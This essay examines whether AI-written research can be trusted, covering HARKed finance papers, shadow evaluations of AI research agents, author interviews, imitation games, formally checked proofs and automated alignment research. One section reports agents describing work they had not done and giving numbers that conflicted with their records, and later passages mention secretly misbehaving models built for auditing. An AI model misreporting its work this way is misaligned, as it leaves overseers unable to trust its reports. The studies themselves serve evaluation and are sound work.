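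Some press coverage in 2026 claimed that reviewers could not distinguish 400 AI-generated finance papers from human ones. The papers came from a project by the finance professors Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov. Their working paper, *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025), describes 288 papers and reports no blind test, so it provides no evidence about whether reviewers can tell such papers from human ones.

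Novy-Marx and Velikov started with more than 30,000 measures calculated from companies' accounts and checked which of them predicted stock returns. After a demanding series of tests, 96 were left. For each of these, a program produced a standard report of the results, and language models then wrote three complete papers based on it. Each version gave its own theoretical reason why the measure should predict returns and cited supporting work, some of which did not exist.

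Researchers call this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A theory gains support by passing a test it could have failed, but a theory written after the test cannot fail it, because its author already knows the result. The risk of building a theory on a chance result grows with the number of measures tested. If none of the 30,000 measures had any predictive value, about 1,500 would pass a single test at the 5% level by luck. Novy-Marx and Velikov used much stricter tests, so this figure is not an estimate of how many of their 96 results are false.

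A reviewer who received only one of the three versions would see a theory followed by data that confirm it, and would probably trust it more than if they had seen the same data used to support three different theories. People were writing theories to fit their results long before language models existed, but each paper took weeks or months. Novy-Marx and Velikov present their project partly as a warning that models can now do this on an industrial scale.

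Reviewers who judged such a paper by how convincing its argument sounds would reward the part that the language model made up. Novy-Marx and Velikov designed the statistical analysis themselves, so even a successful blind test would have shown little about the models' research ability beyond their skill at explaining a known result.

### What a reviewer can check in a few hours

Reviewers rarely have time to repeat an experiment. In Si and colleagues' execution study, reviewers spent less than an hour on each paper, while one run of The AI Scientist can take more than 15 hours.

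In a few hours, a careful reviewer can compare a paper's claims with its figures and tables, look up the references and decide whether the experiment could answer the question. She may also notice that a standard comparison is missing, or recognise the idea from an earlier paper. These checks would have caught the made-up citations in the finance papers and about half of the faults in The AI Scientist's successful paper.

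A reviewer cannot tell from the paper alone whether the experiment took place as described. If the authors supply their code and data, she can check whether the training and test sets overlap, or whether the method differs from its description. Few reviewers take the time to do this.

Even the code and data usually don't show how many other runs the authors threw away, or whether the hypothesis came before the results. To check these things, a reviewer would need a complete log of the system's runs or a research plan the authors registered before starting. A log would be easier to get from an automated system than from a person, since software can record everything it does.

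Ordinary peer review depends on authors doing much of this checking first. They usually know their data well and risk their reputations if they publish something false. An automated system has no reputation to risk, and the people who run it may not know the work. Eliot Cowan, the founder of Autoscience, told Buntz that his company sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read. If the company submitted an unread paper, the reviewers could be the first people to examine it.

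Reviewers who have worked on the same question are much better able to judge the work. In a shadow evaluation, AI agents work on the research question from an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors review what the agents produce.

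## Closer examination by people who know the problem

Two projects in mid-2026 examined research more closely than ordinary peer review does. One used shadow evaluations to test AI agents, and in the other a journal editor asked people to explain the papers they had submitted.

### Two questions with no published answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports shadow evaluations based on two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. An agent that repeats a published study may find the answer online or remember it from training, and its paper is then weak evidence of its research ability. If the study is unpublished, the agent has to find its own answer. A study's authors also know which approaches look promising but fail, because they have usually tried some of them.

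One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's persona, such as how cautious or cheerful it is, by adjusting the numbers the model learned in training. The other was how to build a detector to accompany TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The detector had to raise an alarm when new data made the predictions less accurate, but ignore harmless changes in the data.

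Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 for model use, further credit for renting processors, and full access to a computer and the web. The agent could delegate work to copies of itself and send drafts to AI reviewing tools. The team extended the deadline from five days to six after both agents submitted drafts that their own reviews rated "Weak Reject".

The agents did not have to find a worthwhile question, and their instructions narrowed the search for an answer. Kirgis and colleagues say the authors gave no hints about promising approaches, but the TabPFN instructions listed four features of models like TabPFN that a good detector should exploit. Both authors later remarked that the agents' first ideas resembled their own, which may be partly due to the instructions.

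### Engineering without help

The agents searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete, typeset papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors.

People stepped in three times but supplied no research ideas. They repaired a fault in OpenClaw (the software that connected the model to its tools), granted the extra day, and asked for a rewrite because the first versions were so hard to read.

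### Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper. Each had worked on the original study and filled in a conference review form.

| | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1 to 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1 to 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |
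| Overall (1 to 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |

Africa saw no principle behind the agent's choice of five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. He also thought its main measure might be circular, because the agent had trained models on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait in their answers. This could make the agent's control over the models look better than it was.

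The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen called this "proof by example". He knew from his own work that these signals fail, so he accepted the results but not the conclusion. The paper gave two conflicting descriptions of the detector that the agent proposed instead. Nguyen recognised one as a published method and the other as part of a different published method.

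A careful non-specialist could have noticed that the traits were hand-picked and that a general rule was drawn from a few failures. Only a specialist could have recognised the borrowed detector, and perhaps only a specialist could have seen that the personas agent's training sets were too small to provoke the bad behaviour under study. Kirgis and colleagues did not send the papers to ordinary blinded reviewers, so the experiment cannot show whether such reviewers would have accepted them.

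The reviewers did find some value in both papers. Africa thought the personas agent had one significant result, that a model can take on the style of a misbehaving model without giving very harmful answers. Nguyen praised the other paper's honest account of its limitations.

Before the main runs, 12 collaborators estimated the chance that the original authors would give an agent's paper at least a weak accept. The median estimate was 30%, and estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Two rejections are consistent with that forecast, because an agent with a 30% chance on each paper would fail on both about half the time.

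### Ideas dropped within a day

The agents' logs record decisions that are not visible in the finished papers. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within the first 14 hours, mostly after small tests. It then spent the remaining days supporting a negative result. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when its first method gave some encouraging results.

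Most of the agent's work on the TabPFN paper went into confirming a conclusion it had reached early. A reader who saw only the paper might have taken its many checks as a sign that the agent had searched thoroughly for a detector. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

The agents' own reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished document, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. It also described the five traits as hand-picked, as Africa later did. But it listed basic faults like this one alongside many small ones, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a lack of judgment and creativity, though some of their coauthors blame faulty reasoning or an inability to abandon an early idea.

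The reviewer's consistent rejections do not show that it was a good judge. Both papers were poor, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

### Reviewers with an answer of their own

Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in his own way. Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. He might have raised the same objection to a good answer that differed from his own.

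The reviewers also coauthored the shadow evaluation study, and some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team discloses this and accepts that its views may have affected the study's design and interpretation.

Kirgis and colleagues defend the design by pointing out that blind reviewers may not know the subject well, and that a company can submit many papers and report only its successes. They also argue that the design resembles how AI might speed up research in practice, where a scientist gives it a question and decides whether the result is useful. They see shadow evaluations as a supplement to blind review and automatic scoring.

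The team responds to the charge of bias by saying that the papers were clearly bad, and some of the evidence for this does not depend on a reviewer's taste. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. The personas paper cited 16 sources, while the human paper on the same question cited 52. The team also invites other experts to judge the material, but it has withheld one of the two papers and that agent's detailed logs because the corresponding human study is still unpublished.

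A more serious problem is that the study lacks a human comparison. Kirgis and colleagues do not report scores for the original papers, and they did not give researchers new to the question six days to attempt it. The original authors had worked for months and used far more computing power. The study therefore shows that the agents fell short of a conference standard, but not how far they fell short of people working under the same limits. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents would fail.

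### A second model and newer ones

To check whether the result came from Opus 4.8 or from OpenClaw, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, using up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and leaving little for testing the best one properly. It did find and use a real dataset in which the data had changed over time or between groups, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes. But like the first agent, it ended with a negative finding and, in the team's view, no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues report no score from the original authors for this paper, so it is weaker evidence than the first two.

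They planned further runs with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar but larger test that included newer models. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions for success. Nine agents each attempted all 15, and none of the 135 resulting papers met every condition.

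An automated judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded the papers, so this was not a shadow evaluation. The test was also strict, because a paper failed if it failed a single item. The most common problem was failing the integrity check, which happened to 114 papers. Most often, they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that conflicted with its records.

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check |
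|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 |
| Each of the other six, including Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 |

The newest models did better here than Opus 4.8, although GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers and may have favoured them. Lee and colleagues also noticed that agents too rarely abandoned approaches that were not working and checked their own results too leniently, much as in the shadow evaluations.

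The result for Opus 4.8 looks inconsistent with the findings of Kirgis and colleagues, who examined logs and found no misrepresented experiments in the final papers. But the two teams used different standards. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent was also told to double-check its copies' work, and it caught five false or invented results before they reached a paper.

### An editor questions ten submitters

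The interrogator in Turing's imitation game could ask questions, which a judge who only reads a paper cannot do. In August 2026, Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the editors-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), questioned the people who had submitted papers, rather than AI systems. He described the results on the journal's blog, and *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives a detailed account.

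Submissions to TMLR had tripled within a year, and single-author submissions had grown thirteenfold. Editors were rejecting about 53% of submissions without sending them to reviewers, up from about 6% in 2023.

Shah informally picked ten papers that were heading for this kind of rejection and invited their authors to talk. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy, and one booked a meeting but did not appear. The other seven met him. They ranged from undergraduates to university teachers and independent researchers.

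He first asked about things any author should know, such as what problem the paper addressed, what its symbols meant and what results it claimed. He also asked about particular formulas, theoretical results and experimental choices.

| How the authors answered | Papers |
|---|---|
| Answered everything | 1 |
| Explained the general idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Could not answer basic questions | 3 |

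All three papers in the last row had a single author, so no author could say a colleague had done the part in question. Two authors seemed to understand almost nothing of their papers, and the third could not find where the text supported several key results claimed in the abstract.

Another author, while explaining an analysis, unintentionally described p-hacking, or changing an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant. A reviewer would probably not have discovered this from the finished paper.

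The author who answered everything had made a major error in one of the paper's main conclusions. Shah found it while reading the paper, and the author admitted it. Shah rejected the paper but allowed a corrected version, an option he did not give the other nine. An author's understanding of a paper evidently does not guarantee that its results are right, so an editor still has to check them.

After the meetings, two of the authors who had failed the basic questions emailed written answers. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, rated both emails as 100% AI-written. If Pangram was right, asking the questions by email would have tested a language model's knowledge of the papers instead of the authors'.

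The interviews are limited evidence about TMLR authors in general, because Shah did not choose the ten papers at random and editors already thought they were all weak. The interviews also do not establish who wrote the papers, since an author who cannot explain a paper may have gotten it from an AI system or a paid ghostwriter. 机器之心 does not report any test of the papers themselves.

### How well genuine authors answer

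Shah also had no comparison group of authors known to have done their own research. He later helped run an experiment with such a group. In *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote and marked short exams about research papers. Thirty-one researchers, mostly PhD students, each answered eight questions on a paper of their own and eight on an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before.

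People averaged 49.7 out of 100 on exams about their own papers and 27.2 on exams about unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen exam on a person's own paper had a higher score than a randomly chosen exam on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. Multiple-choice questions hardly separated the two groups, because people could search the paper for the answer. Questions about why the authors had made a choice, or when their method would fail, separated them much better.

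Genuine authors lost half the marks on average, and three of the 31 did worse on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one. Some ran out of time, some objected that the marking was rigid, and three were asked about parts that a coauthor had handled. Even at the best cut-off, the exam would have wrongly flagged about one author in five.

These results suggest caution about the three TMLR papers whose authors knew the general idea but not the details, since real authors forget details too. Forgetting is a much less plausible explanation when authors can't say what problem their own paper addresses.

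Preparation did not always help people pass as authors. One participant had an AI system explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand and scored 1.3, compared with 51 on their own paper. Another participant, who knew the field, prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6, close to the 53.1 on their own paper. Payan and colleagues therefore treat a good score as evidence that someone could check the work, not that they did it. They also note that a knowledgeable author can still invent data.

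## Does writing that passes for a scientist's show research ability?

Human scientists get jobs and grants largely because of what they write. A funding panel reads a research proposal and decides whether its author could do the work. If the panel would trust a person who wrote the proposal, it seems inconsistent to dismiss a machine that wrote an equally good one.

This argument is strongest when the text would be hard to get right by imitation alone. Stock phrases can make an abstract convincing, but correctly objecting to a particular calculation in a new paper takes knowledge of the subject and some reasoning about the case. Scientists who rated individual criticisms judged more than half of GPT-5.2's to be correct, important and well supported. It is hard to explain how a system could keep finding real faults through fluency alone, without the relevant knowledge.

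However, panels have always considered degrees, earlier papers and references as well as the text. Good scientific prose used to be evidence of research ability too, because learning to write like a cardiologist took years of work in cardiology, and most people who managed it learned to do research along the way. A language model can now produce such prose in seconds, so readers can infer much less from it. The same caution applies to a person who had a chatbot write the plan, so it isn't simply a prejudice against machines.

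### When complex writing became a bad sign

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, a team from Cornell and Berkeley, looked for this change in scientists' own papers. Their study, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), covers about 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from three repositories: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

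To find the AI-assisted preprints, the team took abstracts from before 2023, when hardly anyone had used ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. A program compared the words in the originals and the rewrites, then looked for the same differences in later abstracts.

The team measured how complex the writing was with the Flesch Reading Ease score:

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

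A lower score means more complex writing. The measure is crude because replacing "use" with "utilize" makes a sentence more complex without changing its meaning. The team used publication as a stand-in for quality, checking whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing went with better odds of publication among preprints without signs of AI help, but with worse odds among AI-assisted ones. The reversal held in all three repositories, and the team found the same pattern for promotional language. The reversal also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference. Those scores are a useful check because they were available for accepted and rejected papers alike, whereas a preprint from spring 2024 had little time to reach a journal.

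Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. That is plausible, but the correlation could have other explanations. More complex prose in AI-assisted papers may partly reflect that the model wrote more of the text, and reviewers who recognised its style may have marked the paper down. The team accepts that it cannot establish causes, but whatever the cause, editors can no longer treat elaborate prose as a sign of good research. The study also has other limits. The team ran its AI detector only on abstracts, the detector would miss heavily edited text, and the data end before today's reasoning models.

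Writing like a scientist was never an entirely fair sign of research ability. After their first detectably AI-assisted preprint, researchers posted more work than similar researchers who had not adopted AI: 36% more on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase reached 89% among researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia. Some of the increase may be an artefact, because people who write more papers have more chances to trigger the detector. If the effect is real, though, the difficulty of writing in English had been holding back people who could do the research.

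Mathijs de Vaan, one of the study's authors, says in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers article *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the next step is to see whether language models can pick out the more rigorous papers. In the physics experiment, AI reviewers rated AI plans nearly a point higher than human ones, so such a tool might reward the same polish.

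### How much passing a test changes the odds

Both sides can accept that able researchers usually write convincingly. They disagree about how often a fluent system without research ability would write convincingly too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why this matters:

odds of ability after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of able researchers ÷ pass rate of fluent but unable systems)

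Suppose able researchers pass a test 98% of the time and fluent systems without research ability pass it 95% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system has research ability by 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03. Someone who had put the chance at 20% (odds of 0.25) should raise it to 20.5%. Ten passes on tests like this would multiply the odds by only about 1.4, even if the results were independent.

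If unable systems pass only 5% of the time, a single pass multiplies the odds that a system is able by 19.6, which raises the probability from 20% to 83%. The table also includes a very demanding test that half of able researchers fail.

| Able researchers who pass | Fluent but unable systems that pass | A pass multiplies the odds by | A fail multiplies the odds by | 20% becomes, after a pass | 20% becomes, after a fail |
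|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 0.40 | 20.5% | 9% |
| 98% | 5% | 19.6 | 0.02 | 83% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 25 | 0.51 | 86% | 11% |

Passing the demanding test is the strongest evidence of research ability in the table, but failing it only halves the odds that a system has that ability.

These rates are invented, but the experiments on abstracts give real rates for the related question of whether the published authors wrote the text. In 2022, reviewers judged 86% of the real abstracts and 32% of ChatGPT's to be real, so a verdict of "real" multiplied the odds that an abstract was real by 2.7. In 2026, the urologists judged 62.4% of the published abstracts and 60.0% of Claude's to be human-written, a factor of 1.04. Similar figures for research ability are harder to get, because researchers would need systems that they already knew could write fluently but couldn't do research.

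The most useful tests are those that a system able to write like a scientist but unable to do research would usually fail, and they tend to involve more than reading the finished text. Researchers can carry out the proposed ideas, as in the execution study, where the AI ideas then lost their lead over the human ones. They can also question the authors, as the editor of TMLR did.

### A sociologist who passed as a physicist

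Long before language models could write papers, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory from interactional expertise, and the distinction fits this dispute well. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, while interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work as specialists do and make reasonable technical judgments about it. People gain interactional expertise by spending a long time talking with those specialists.

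Collins was his own main example. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) explains that he could not do a calculation, contribute to the physicists' papers or help build their apparatus. But from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences and talked physics with them over coffee and meals.

A gravitational-wave physicist tested how much Collins had learned by putting seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field. Nine more specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and two picked him as the real physicist. *Nature* reported the result in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins rejects the suggestion of a hoax and says he passed because he understood the subject.

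None of the nine identified him correctly, which is impressive, but they all read the same two sets of answers. Another physicist's answers, or seven different questions, might have made the choice easier.

Collins took a larger test in 2015, after drifting away from the field. He and eight other people answered eight questions, and several groups marked the answers without knowing who wrote them. The maximum score was 32 points.

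| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their colleagues and well above scientists from a neighbouring field. The social scientists, who had no special knowledge of the subject, gave everyone roughly the same mark. A text can therefore contain evidence of expertise that only some judges can recognise, so a test judged by non-specialists would be close to the first row of the Bayes table.

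Specialists also rely on knowledge that a blind test hides from them. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber co-wrote a paper claiming a link between gamma-ray bursts and gravitational waves he believed he had detected. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility in the field. The paper looked respectable to an outsider, and almost twenty years later it passed arXiv's automated screening.

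Collins's result partly supports the sceptics, because someone who could not do the physics passed a test set by physicists. But it also shows that passing can take real understanding. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), a paper on these imitation games, describes interactional expertise as the medium of communication in peer review. Reviewers often judge methods they have never used. An AI system with only interactional expertise might therefore make a competent reviewer, even if it could not do the research.

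#### Objections to the distinction

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that a computer could not have humanlike intelligence without a body to experience the world. On this view, Collins could learn less from conversation than he thought. The AI researcher Doug Lenat countered with Madeleine, a woman severely disabled from birth who had become entirely fluent through conversation. Evan Selinger and other philosophers replied that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back.

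Collins argues that a group needs bodies to develop a language, but that an individual may be able to learn it without one. There would be no language of tennis if nobody could play, but someone who talks to players for long enough can learn what playing involves. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes a description of a related test in which judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people with full colour vision. The researchers argued that colour-blind people had spent their lives hearing other people talk about colour.

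Another objection is that in some fields, talking is a large part of the work. Researchers choose questions, spot flaws in designs and construct proofs largely in words and symbols. The distinction between talking about research and doing it is clearest for skills such as aligning a laser. Language models also don't fit neatly into either category. They have not spent years in conversation with physicists, but many can do the calculations that Collins could not.

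The result also depends on the questions. All eight questions in 2015 called for explanations, and a request for a long calculation would presumably have exposed Collins at once. His two tests therefore show only that an interactional expert can pass some imitation games among specialists.

### Proofs that readers can check

A competent reader can check each step of a proof on the page, which isn't possible with an abstract or a plan. The result of that check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how much of the subject the writer understands.

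In *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) tested readers on proofs of this kind. Their program solved elementary problems, such as showing that the overlap of two open sets is open, in steps that resembled a mathematician's. It then used templates to turn the steps into sentences. It always wrote the same text for the same proof, so the team could not run it several times and choose the most natural version.

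For each of five problems, the team posted three proofs on Gowers's blog, one by the program, one by an undergraduate and one by a PhD student. The team asked readers to comment on the proofs and score their clarity and style, without mentioning that a program was involved. Nobody suspected that a machine had written any of the proofs, although readers criticised the program's writing and preferred the human versions for most of the problems.

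The team then told readers that one proof in each set came from a program and asked them to vote on which. Roughly half chose correctly, compared with the third expected from guessing, and slightly under half of those said they were certain. Each problem received at least 300 votes. The program was at a disadvantage because it ended every proof with "we are done", which many readers noticed. Ganesalingam and Gowers could not tell how many of the voters were mathematicians, so they do not claim that the program fooled experts.

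The proofs' correctness did not depend on either vote. A proof that readers recognized as the program's was still valid, and it showed that the program could solve the problem. That ability was narrow, since other programs of the time could already solve such problems.

#### From exercises to open problems

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten AI results, each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. People prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that produced the results, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI also published versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

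The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had tried without success. This omission matters less than it would for a paper about an experiment, because a correct proof remains correct however many other attempts failed. The number of failures would still show how reliable the system is.

A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

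Human readers have to check the results that lack a formal version, and many remain unverified. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. When International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* appeared, mathematicians had not confirmed several of the most famous claims, including proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major question in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

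Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company kept the 1,147-page text private while a committee examined it. Outside mathematicians cannot check the proof until the text is public.

Lean confirms that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but someone must still check that the statement is the one mathematicians cared about. Lean also cannot establish that a result is new or important. According to the *Hindustan Times* article, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge studied OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. The team found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean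 version does solve the problem.

Mathematicians struggled to read that paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), they say they believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned very little from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, says it "is not written for humans". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University made a similar complaint to Scientific American about the October release, calling some of the manuscripts AI slop and saying he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

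This model could easily have failed a test of scientific writing, so bad prose is poor evidence that a system cannot do research. The formally checked results are much better evidence of research ability than passing a blind test, because a fluent system without mathematical ability would almost never produce a long proof that Lean accepts.

The October manuscripts are mainly evidence that the model can answer questions, and weaker evidence that it can choose them. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some of the problems were so specialised that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

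Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check much of the work. AI agents did badly in the shadow evaluations of open-ended computer science research that summer.

### Alignment research done by AI

Proposals to have AI systems do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, depend heavily on how far the results can be checked. Researchers can test some of this work with experiments. For example, they can train a model to misbehave in secret and see whether a new auditing method finds the problem, or attack a safeguard and see whether it holds. Experts have to judge other parts, such as an argument that safety tests on today's models will remain informative for much more capable ones.

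The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), bases his view on the difference between alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods and the rest, which he calls "conceptual alignment research". He is most optimistic about automating the first kind, and proposes using a great deal of it to help automate the second safely. Overall, he thinks there is "a real shot" at success.

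Carlsmith's optimism comes partly from the record of ordinary science. In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he writes that much alignment research seems comparable to biology, physics or computer science. He thinks people have evaluated work in those fields fairly well, or at least better than they have evaluated philosophy and predictions about the future.

Carlsmith acknowledges that experiments still need interpretation. Someone has to understand the property being tested well enough to notice when one measurement captures it better than another. In the shadow evaluation, the AI agent that studied language models' personas ran hundreds of experiments, but its reviewer suspected that the agent's main measure was circular.

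In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which developers first confirm that AI agents are not secretly pursuing their own goals, then start by having them do experimental alignment work, such as writing code and designing evaluations. They argue that even honest agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, which could lead a company to release a dangerous system by mistake.

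Their main reason is that alignment research involves many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people systematically misjudge. If reviewers share a blind spot, they will pass sound and unsound arguments at similar rates, and adding more reviewers will not help much. Something like this may have happened when a large panel overrated the AI research ideas relative to the human ones.

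Carlsmith's proposal and this objection differ mostly on how much progress on checkable problems will help people judge the others. A proof assistant such as Lean can certify a theorem about a simplified model of an AI system, but people still have to decide whether the real system resembles the model. Developers could measure part of the risk by giving reviewers safety arguments with deliberate mistakes and counting how many they approve. But they could only plant kinds of mistakes they already know how to recognise, and reviewers might miss a new kind much more often.
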